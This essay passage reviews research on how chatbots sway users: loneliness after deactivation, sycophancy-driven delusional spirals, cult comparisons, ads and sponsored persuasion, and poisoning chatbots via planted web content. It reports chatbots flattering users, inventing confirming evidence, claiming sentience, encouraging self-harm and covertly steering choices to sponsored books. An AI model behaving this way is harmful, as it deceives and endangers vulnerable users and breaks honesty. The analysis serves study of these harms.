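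A recent experiment complicates another defence of chatbots, that most use is practical and practical use doesn't make people captive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. About 84% of them used AI mostly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

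Participants said that without AI they had asked other people for help. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who give something up may try harder to fill the time well, so some of the benefit could come from the experiment itself. Still, this is the most direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use reduces contact with other people. Flattery and emotional attachment aren't needed to explain the effect, since someone who asks a chatbot about a spreadsheet misses a conversation with a colleague who might also have asked how they were.

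## Delusional spirals and the comparison with cults

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite his case from The New York Times in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They add that the Human Line Project, which supports people who say chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 similar cases, and that reporters have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

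A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief by confirming each other. The term is better than "AI psychosis", which journalists often use, because the people in the reported cases mostly have delusions, without the hallucinations and disordered thinking that often come with them in psychosis.

### How a spiral builds

A spiral can start with a tentative idea, such as a user wondering whether a pattern she has noticed in prime numbers matters to physics. The chatbot praises the idea and adds technical terms and implications she had not thought of. She takes the agreement as evidence and comes back with a bolder version. Because the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, her bolder claim and its own earlier praise both make it more likely to agree again.

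A chatbot's agreement can quickly mislead someone. Suppose she starts out 10% sure of her idea, which is odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a correct idea as with a wrong one. Each agreeing reply then doubles her odds. After three replies they are 8 to 9, so she is 47% sure. After five she is 78% sure, and after ten about 99%.

Her mistake is the doubling. The strength of a reply as evidence is the chance of getting it if the idea is right, divided by the chance of getting it if the idea is wrong. For a chatbot that always agrees, both chances are 100% and the ratio is 1, so she should still be 10% sure however many times it agrees. If the chatbot agreed with every correct idea and 90% of wrong ones, ten agreeing replies could justify a rise to about 24%, but only if each were an independent judgment. The tenth is not independent, because the model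 wrote it from a conversation that already contained nine rounds of praise.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a chatbot that gives users examples chosen to fit whatever they have suggested. A user who thinks the examples are a fair sample of the world grows steadily more confident in her suggestion. Across many such users, the proportion favouring each possible answer does not change on average, so they become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

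They tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers were even. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary version also raised people's confidence about as much as a version instructed to confirm their guesses. A five-minute puzzle is very different from a delusion, but the experiment suggests that people can become more confident in a wrong belief without being vulnerable or lavishly flattered.

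### What the formal models assume and show

Many people know that chatbots flatter, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models how they can still be misled if they underestimate the flattery. In the model, two users with opposite views ask the same AI for advice, and the AI tilts its advice towards each user's view. Each user subtracts the tilt she expects, but takes any extra tilt as evidence for her own view. The two end up further apart than they began if the unexpected tilt is more than half the original gap between them. If they start 10 points apart, for example, an unexpected tilt of 6 points drives them further apart, while one of 4 lets them move closer.

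Chandra and colleagues built a fuller model of a conversation. Their simulated user wants to know which of two answers is true, starts undecided, and reasons perfectly from what she hears. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. The chatbot then either reports one of them at random (an impartial reply) or reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if that means inventing evidence (a sycophantic reply). The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

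With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened half the time, because the user became certain of whichever answer she happened to mention first. The rate rose significantly even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage.

The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to make the chatbot truthful, so that it could choose which facts to report but not invent any. The other was to warn the user, who then tried to judge from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was. Both made spirals less common, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Warned users did best against extreme flattery, which they could detect, and worse against moderate flattery. They were also misled more often by selected truths than by inventions, apparently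 because selection is harder to spot. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

The model shows that a user can spiral without being foolish, but it can't show how common spirals are. It also makes the very large assumption that the user learns about the question only from the chatbot. In Lifton's terms, her milieu was under control before the conversation began. Most people could ask a friend or look the matter up. A user who starts undecided between two answers is also easier to mislead than one who starts nearly sure of the truth, as most people do about whether they live in a false universe.

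*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) also models the influence of the outside world. In its model, a user's belief tends to settle into one of two stable states, one true and one false, and the feedback between user and chatbot forms a barrier between them. Weak contrary evidence doesn't change a deluded user's belief, but strong, authentic evidence can push it over the barrier to the true state. Real patients may respond less to evidence than the model predicts, since therapists have found that flatly contradicting a delusion often fails.

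In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. They simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a small OpenAI model played an anxious employee whose colleagues had left him out of a lunch, and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia in either speaker's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. However, some of the simulated chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia, and a model playing an anxious man is weak evidence of how real people behave. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative, though two of them report seeing similar dynamics among their own patients in British clinics.

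### Nineteen users' conversations

The best evidence about real spirals comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled every message using 28 categories that the team developed by reading the logs.

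It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that he would be interviewed, monitored "a little" and eventually "heavily recruited". About half the logs included pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel. One person started by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a living version of one of the characters.

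After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This could mean that affection kept people talking, or that people who were already absorbed became affectionate. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4% of these cases, and in about 10% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

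These percentages describe spirals that had already happened. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so the percentages can't be used to estimate an ordinary user's risk. The labels are also rough, because the language model's labels matched the human majority's only 77.9% of the time on a test sample.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages to test whether the chatbots helped cause the delusions or only echoed them. Their statistical model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this effect then fades. The model fitted the logs of the 19 people much better when it included chatbots' influence on users than when it did not.

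Users tended to set off surges of delusional statements, which the chatbots then tended to prolong. Users' messages had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbots, but it faded fastest. The chatbots' effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest effect overall was of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this effect raised the odds of a further delusional statement at least sevenfold.

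A worsening illness or a run of sleepless nights could affect both what a user writes now and what he writes an hour later, so the timing doesn't prove cause. But if the result is right, starting a fresh conversation should help, since it removes the earlier messages. Some users worked hard to avoid a fresh start. One asked his chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, and pasted it into one new conversation after another.

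For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. They had often started by using the chatbot for practical work, then drifted into emotional support, role-play or ambitious theories, and some came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Some publicised their discoveries or tried to patent them. They also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. The interviewees were recalling an experience they now regard as a delusion, so their accounts have the same weakness as former members' accounts of their groups.

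Where Moore and colleagues could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a test with simulated users found GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, much less sycophantic and more likely to push back. But the Stanford logs also show GPT-5 flattering users and endorsing delusions. The logs are therefore a better guide to how a spiral works than to how often spirals occur with current models.

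### Psychiatric cases and OpenAI's estimate

Psychiatrists have mostly had to work from press reports. *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, a 2026 review by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, discusses how chatbots may help to create delusions and how to protect users. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, an earlier version examined 17 reported cases, and Morrin described the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one". Three beliefs recurred among the users: that they were having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths, that the AI was conscious or divine, and that it returned their love.

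Published case reports show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's role. In one, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, which told her that she was not crazy. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. Doctors in San Francisco treated her in hospital and the delusions went away, but the psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medicine, restarted the stimulants and gone back to long sessions with chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a second case, in which drugs set off the episode and the chatbot confirmed the beliefs. A third report, about a student in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, is more troubling because neither he nor his family had any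 history of mental illness.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to roughly 560,000 people a week. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, point out that nobody outside the company has checked the figure and that it doesn't separate delusions connected with AI from other delusions.

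OpenAI's figure is compatible with ChatGPT causing no psychosis at all, although it is often quoted as if ChatGPT had made half a million people ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which would be more than 2.5 million people in a group of 800 million, before counting anyone with mania. Most of them would not show signs of illness to a chatbot in a given week. The figure does show that a very large number of people who may be losing touch with reality are talking to a product that tends to agree with them. In tests that Au Yeung and colleagues describe, every model encouraged simulated users' delusions to some extent, and models offered help or safety advice in only about 40% of the cases that called for it.

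Au Yeung and colleagues are undecided about whether "AI psychosis" should become a separate diagnosis. A name would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, as they already ask about drugs, and would help regulators count cases. But existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, and the term implies that AI causes the psychosis, which nobody has established.

### Whether chatbots make healthy people psychotic

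More than a billion people use chatbots, so sceptics argue that hospitals would have seen an obvious rise in psychosis if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic. They think people who were going to fall ill anyway now have delusions about chatbots. Delusions have long featured technology. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television.

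The objection is a good argument against a large effect but a weak one against a small effect. Suppose that 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic illness each year and that chatbots add one more. The rate would rise by less than 4%, which would be easy to miss among ordinary changes in diagnosis and record-keeping. Among 1.2 billion users, though, it would mean 12,000 extra cases a year. Many spirals would also be missing from the statistics, because someone who spends six months and his savings on an imaginary invention may not see a psychiatrist.

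In reply, some researchers point to a finding, cited in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), that a disproportionate number of cases are first episodes of psychosis. If chatbots only gave existing patients something new to talk about, more of the people affected would probably have a long history of illness. The finding is at most suggestive, though, because everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, often after years of undetected vulnerability, and reporters may prefer stories about people who had seemed well.

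A better reply to the objection is that chatbots could do serious harm by deepening or prolonging delusions in people who were already at risk. Danish psychiatrists' notes describe 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, and such patients would not add to a count of new cases. Chatbots can also respond to a user's delusion and help develop it, which television could not. The law of undue influence has always been most concerned with vulnerable people, so the question of undue influence would remain even if chatbots endangered only them.

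### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In November 2025 two American legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of families and users, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. Moore and colleagues report that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers the following month to demand protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

The two organisations accused ChatGPT of emotional manipulation, "supercharging AI delusions" and acting as a "suicide coach" in the title of their press release, which Moore and colleagues cite. The attorneys general warned in their letter, which Au Yeung and colleagues quote, that such AI is a danger to the public, including children.

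In August 2025, three months before the seven suits, OpenAI described changes to ChatGPT meant to make it more empathic, refer users to help such as crisis hotlines, and pass a conversation to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. These measures deal with emergencies more than with false beliefs that build up over weeks, as Torres's did. The suits' claims remain allegations. A complaint quotes the conversations that help the plaintiff, and it would take a trial to compare them with the rest of the log, the user's medical history and the company's own safety tests.

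### The comparison with cults

People who compare chatbots to cults usually begin with the praise. Amanda Montell, the American author of *Cultish*, a book about the language of fanatical groups, likens it to love-bombing, the overwhelming affection that some groups show to newcomers. The two are alike in that recruits to the Unification Church and users in the Stanford logs constantly heard how special they were. But a group that love-bombs people usually goes on to make demands, and withdraws its affection from those who refuse. A chatbot's praise doesn't depend on obedience in this way. If a user drops his theory and asks for a recipe, the chatbot will still help, and will probably compliment him too.

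Tom Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London who co-wrote the *Lancet Psychiatry* review, draws a comparison with coercive control, a pattern of abuse in which one partner isolates, monitors and dominates the other. This fits Torres's break with his family better than love-bombing does. It fits less well elsewhere, because an abuser enforces his wishes with punishment, whereas Au Yeung and colleagues describe users who welcomed the chance to hand their decisions to a chatbot.

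Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, is more interested in how chatbots differ from cults. "I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket," she told Nautilus in *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), adding that she does carry Claude. Sharing a delusion with other people usually takes a lot of effort or bad luck, while a chatbot is always available. People who encourage a false belief also have their own contact with the world, whereas a conversation with a chatbot always centres on the user. Osler doubts that developers can fully fix this, because a chatbot can check the capital of France but has to take a user's word about her own life to be useful as a confidant.

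The differences she describes make it easier to get involved with a chatbot than with a cult. But whether a chatbot can do what Lifton and Schein described depends on the conditions their theories treat as essential.

Control of information is the condition all the theories share, but a chatbot doesn't have it. The user can search the web and contact friends on the same phone. He can still create something similar for himself by talking to the chatbot for most of the day and believing it over everyone else. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how ordinary knowledge can come to seem irrelevant beside the private understanding a person has built up with a chatbot. Outsiders may find that understanding just as hard to challenge, even though nobody is keeping them away. Isolation also varies between users. Torres cut off his family, while volunteers who used a sycophantic chatbot for three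 weeks spent as much time with other people as before.

Dependence fits the comparison with cults much better. Users in the Stanford logs feared that an update would erase "their" chatbot and devised rituals to keep it alive. One user realized that his chatbot might have lied to him, but stayed loyal because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Similarly, Galanter found that many former members of the Unification Church still felt loyal to it years after leaving.

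Conversations with chatbots only partly form a closed system of explanation. Chatbots in the logs sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's theory, as the groups Singer described dismissed criticism. But Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots give up their positions too readily when a user challenges them. A sect would not last long if its leader dropped the doctrine whenever a member expressed doubt. With a chatbot, the system stays closed for as long as the user wants, which is dangerous because a deluded user does want it closed.

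The comparison is weakest when it comes to attacks on a person's old identity. Cellmates shouted at Dr Vincent until he saw himself as a criminal, and Synanon's members attacked one another's childhoods. In the Stanford logs, by contrast, chatbots told users that they were geniuses and prophets. These users also had no group of peers around them, except for the few who found others online through spiralism, a loose movement built around supposedly awakened chatbots.

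The beliefs also have a different source. Vincent's captors had a doctrine before they met him, and so did the Unification Church. In a spiral, the chatbot usually takes up an idea or hope that the user brought and makes it grander. Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* quotes Jared Moore, first author on the study of the logs, as saying that the problem is less "the evil AI" than a badly adjusted habit of deferring to users. That makes it hard to say whose will has replaced the user's own, which is the question in the older cases on undue influence. A company may profit from the hours a user spends with its chatbot, but it gains nothing from his belief that he has discovered faster-than-light travel.

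## Promotional messaging about and through chatbots

In a delusional spiral, it is often hard to say who wanted the user to hold the belief. It is easier with promotion, because someone pays to spread a message and hopes to gain when people accept it.

Advertising is promotion that a sponsor pays for, usually to sell something. Propaganda is an organised effort to shape public opinion for a cause. Some definitions include dishonesty, such as Pierre's in his interview with Frances, where he defines propaganda as misrepresenting the truth for political purposes. Edward Bernays, the American pioneer of public relations, used the word more neutrally in his 1928 book *Propaganda*, which treated the deliberate shaping of mass opinion as a normal part of democracy. The neutral sense is more useful here because a campaign can mislead people without stating anything false.

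The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Hiding a payment for a recommendation can be deceptive even when everything in the recommendation is true, because people trust praise more when they think nobody paid for it.

### Promotion of chatbots

Claims about what a chatbot can do are fairly easy to check. DoNotPay sold its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle the case.

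Claims about what a chatbot feels are harder to deal with. Replika has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares". Some buyers will take this as a slogan, as they would a bank's promise to be there for them, but a user whose companion tells him every evening how much it missed him has a reason to take it literally.

Openly advertising a chatbot as a friend can also fail. Friend, a start-up that sells a chatbot worn as a pendant, spent more than $1 million on posters in the New York subway in 2025. Passengers covered many of them with hostile graffiti. They knew who had paid for the posters and what the company wanted, so they could argue back.

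Paid posts by online creators are harder to recognise. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identifies more than 80 influencers on X who have "likely" been paid to recommend articles that mostly favour the AI industry. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, and payment for these is inferred. One disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, a group with undisclosed donors and links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

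Hidden payments are common in online politics generally. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting operation in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections without disclosing that they were paid. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) mentions influencers who were paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California and did not disclose this in their posts. The state's ethics commission investigated and closed the case without fines.

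The AI industry also funds super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and Andreessen's investment firm. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by such groups. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

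Neither slogan mentions AI, and the group behind the Utah ad is called Think Big, so a viewer could easily recognise a campaign ad without realising that AI investors had paid for it. But the money has not made the industry popular, and Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties.

### How repetition raises belief

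Anyone who pays 80 people to recommend the same articles is paying partly for repetition. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated in 1977 that repeating a statement makes it seem truer. They asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements, some true and some false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new ones did not rise. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found an average effect of 0.49 standard deviations when it compared repeated statements with new ones. At that size, the average repeated statement would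 seem truer than about 69% of new ones.

Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repeating a false statement, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made people more inclined to accept it even when it contradicted what they knew.

The effect of repetition has limits, however. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber found in 2021 that the second encounter with a statement increases belief the most and that each later one adds less. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found in 2018 that seeing an invented news headline once made it more believable later, but that repetition did nothing for the claim that the Earth is a perfect square. Repetition can help an advertiser by making a claim that people were unsure about seem somewhat more likely, but this is a much smaller effect than replacing someone's convictions.

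### Advertisements beside and inside answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026). Adults on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan may see ads, while people on the more expensive plans do not.

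OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company keeps ads separate from answers. A separate system picks the ad based on its relevance and advertisers' bids. The ad usually appears under the answer, and by default the chat model has no access to the ad. If the user's settings allow, the ad system can also use past chats, so what users have confided to ChatGPT can affect which ads they see.

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, as updated on 20 November 2026, also rule out political ads, ads that imitate ChatGPT's own voice, and ads in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or vulnerability such as grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. These conditions overlap a good deal with the vulnerabilities in California's definition of undue influence.

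The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* questions whether software can reliably recognise a sensitive conversation, and objects that users cannot check whether answers favour a product. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but gives no figures. Trust would also hold steady if answers were slanted and nobody noticed, though none of this is evidence that they are slanted.

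OpenAI has loosened its rules on who may advertise. Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026 that the company did not allow ads for legal advice, but by 20 November licensed lawyers in the United States could place them.

Google puts ads closer to the answer in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes ads that appear as entries in the AI's list of recommendations. In some formats, the Gemini model writes an explanation of how the product suits the person's question. Google calls the explanation independent and labels the ad "Sponsored". An entrepreneur quoted in MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) asked for coffee makers and found a paid listing in the middle of the ordinary results. In October, Google appeared to be testing a format with paid and unpaid products under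 a single heading that mentioned both. Schwartz, who writes about search engines for a living, could not tell from screenshots which products were ads (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, 2026).

Google says people click on sponsored listings in AI Mode about as often as on ordinary ones (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). This could mean the ads are useful or that people do not notice the difference.

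Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions that he is sleeping badly. An assistant paid for by advertising would have an incentive to look for something to sell him, and he could not tell whether this had affected its advice. Even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers, the company argues, would give it an incentive to keep people talking. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic also mocked ads in chatbots in a Super Bowl commercial, so its pledge also promotes Claude, and it has not ruled out changing the policy.

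### What sponsored recommendations do to choices

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the best experiment on this question. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495, either by using a search engine or by talking to one of five leading language models. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

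Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
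| Chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Instructions to persuade people and hide the attempt | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the model to sell the sponsored books had a large effect. The models praised those books and described the others briefly or with discouraging caveats. How they described the others best predicted people's choices. Because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, this advice contained no information about which books were better. The method would have worked equally well for any book in the catalogue, which is the warning sign of manipulation.

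The labels had surprisingly little effect. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, though the figures are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The two groups were also in separate experiments, a couple of weeks apart. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. A "Sponsored" label shows that someone paid to promote one book, but not that the lukewarm remarks about the other four are part of the same sales pitch.

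The participants didn't seem to feel cheated. They could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and hardly at all in the search group. But little was at stake, since nobody was spending their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. People would probably choose a mortgage more carefully.

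These results are more worrying for some products than for others. OpenAI's stated design, which puts the ad outside the answer and gives the model no access to it, is closer to the neutral chatbot that swayed few people. Google's explanations of why a sponsored product suits the user are closer to the labelled sales pitch, although nothing in Google's description suggests that Gemini is instructed to disparage the alternatives.

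Warning people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them may work better than only telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people changed their views on policy less when they knew beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Nearly everyone in the experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, so the useful information was the chatbot's purpose.

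Users can also reduce sponsored recommendations by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the company running the service gently encouraged them to. In the new tests, the most effective short request a user could add cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. However, users have to suspect a problem before they add such a request, and a company could adjust its instructions to get around it.

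### Agents that buy

In all these experiments, the person made the final choice, but an AI agent with access to a user's accounts can make that choice for her. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, could order groceries through a web browser, although the company trained it to ask for the user's approval before placing an order.

Approving the order gives the user only limited protection. If the company running an agent earns a commission from some shops, the user may never see the products that the agent passed over. In English law, a human agent who takes a secret commission has to hand it over to the client. Anthropic requires users to start purchases themselves, which rules out unprompted selling but does not settle how the agent should choose between two shops.

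AI agents may resist some kinds of promotion better than people do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had agents shop in a simulated online store. The agents were less likely to choose products with a "sponsored" tag but more likely to choose those the store endorsed. A product's position on the page also affected their choices. Sellers could therefore start writing product pages to persuade agents, using sales pitches that the buyer would never read.

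Purchases also remove one obstacle to claims of undue influence by giving a court a transaction to cancel. An agent with access to a lonely man's bank account would be in much the same position as the neighbour who paid Pritler's bills.

### Planting material for chatbots to repeat

Someone who can't pay to appear in a chatbot's answers can try flooding the web with a claim so that chatbots repeat it, a tactic often called "LLM grooming". This may work because many chatbots search the web before answering, and all of them learn from text collected there.

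The main example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to filter out unreliable sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

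Researchers writing in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* later in 2025 found much less. Four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers, and 8% of answers referred to the network's sites, often while warning that the claims were disputed. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources had covered. The two tests used different questions, so both results may be right. Planted material seems to work best on topics with little reliable coverage, so it is more likely to spread a rumour about a small-town mayor than to change what chatbots write about a famous war.

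Marketers use similar methods for ordinary businesses. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding things like quotations and statistics to a web page could make it up to 40% more visible in AI-written answers. If the statistics are true, this is no worse than putting them in a brochure.

### Political advertisements made with AI

Campaigns also use AI to make the ads themselves. In October 2025, as the parties prepared for the November 2026 midterms, the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted a video in which Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, appears to say of a government shutdown that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had given that quote to a news site, but the footage was a deepfake, as a small label disclosed. Because the quote was real, any false impression came from how the deepfake delivered it.

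Campaign spending on such ads doesn't show that they change anyone's mind. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, on 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and its effect on how people intended to vote was too small to distinguish from zero. Those ads did not use AI. A convincing fake might have a larger effect, because viewers would take it as evidence of what the candidate had said, but AI-generated stock footage should have about the same effect as ordinary stock footage.

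### What users can recognise and discount

People can discount a message, such as a subway poster or a labelled ad under a chatbot's answer, when they know that someone paid for it and roughly what the payer wants. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) makes the same point about billboards and used-car salesmen. Even careful readers can't do this with an influencer's undisclosed paid post, a planted web page or a slanted chatbot answer, because nothing shows them that it is promotional.

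Most of these methods don't depend on trust built up in earlier conversations with a chatbot. A paid influencer relies on his followers' trust, and a planted claim relies on people's general faith in chatbots. Earlier conversations matter mainly when the chatbot itself makes the recommendation. Lachman imagines a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her exhaustion, her divorce and her debts. When the hospital offers extra shifts at reduced pay, she asks the chatbot whether to take them. No advertiser is involved, but the hospital pays for the chatbot, which has enough information about her to choose an argument that would work.

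Nobody has measured how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when a user has built up trust in it over months. Participants in the study by Salvi and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on the whole task, with a chatbot they had never used before. Months of good advice might make a user far less suspicious of a paid recommendation, but might also make her angrier if she found out it was paid for.

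OpenAI's ban on ads in emotionally dependent conversations is meant to protect the users who trust ChatGPT most, but it covers only those conversations. A widower who talks to ChatGPT about his grief every night should see no ads while he does so, but he may see one the next morning when he asks it for a recipe.

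## Engineered social media activity

A social media feed is harder to discount than a labelled advertisement, because readers also use it to judge what other people think and cannot tell from the feed how far it differs from real opinion.

### Two ways to misrepresent public opinion

The posts a platform ranks usually come from real people, but the selection may be skewed. Suppose 5% of the posts about a new cycle lane come from residents who are furious about it, and furious posts get the most replies. Software that ranks by replies might fill 40% of a reader's feed with them. Although every post is sincere, she would wrongly conclude that anger about the lane is widespread.

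In astroturfing, outsiders invent fake supporters. If a property developer secretly runs 15 of the 20 accounts that praise his plan, a reader may count 20 opinions when there are at most six, his own and those of the other five accounts. Agreement is good evidence only when people reach it independently, so the reader makes the same mistake as a chatbot user who treats ten agreeable replies as ten separate judgments.

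Astroturfing has to deceive people to work, which makes it manipulation by almost any definition. A platform, by contrast, may rank posts only to keep people reading. It can change its ranking at any time, but it has to find fake accounts before it can remove them.

### Experiments on ranking

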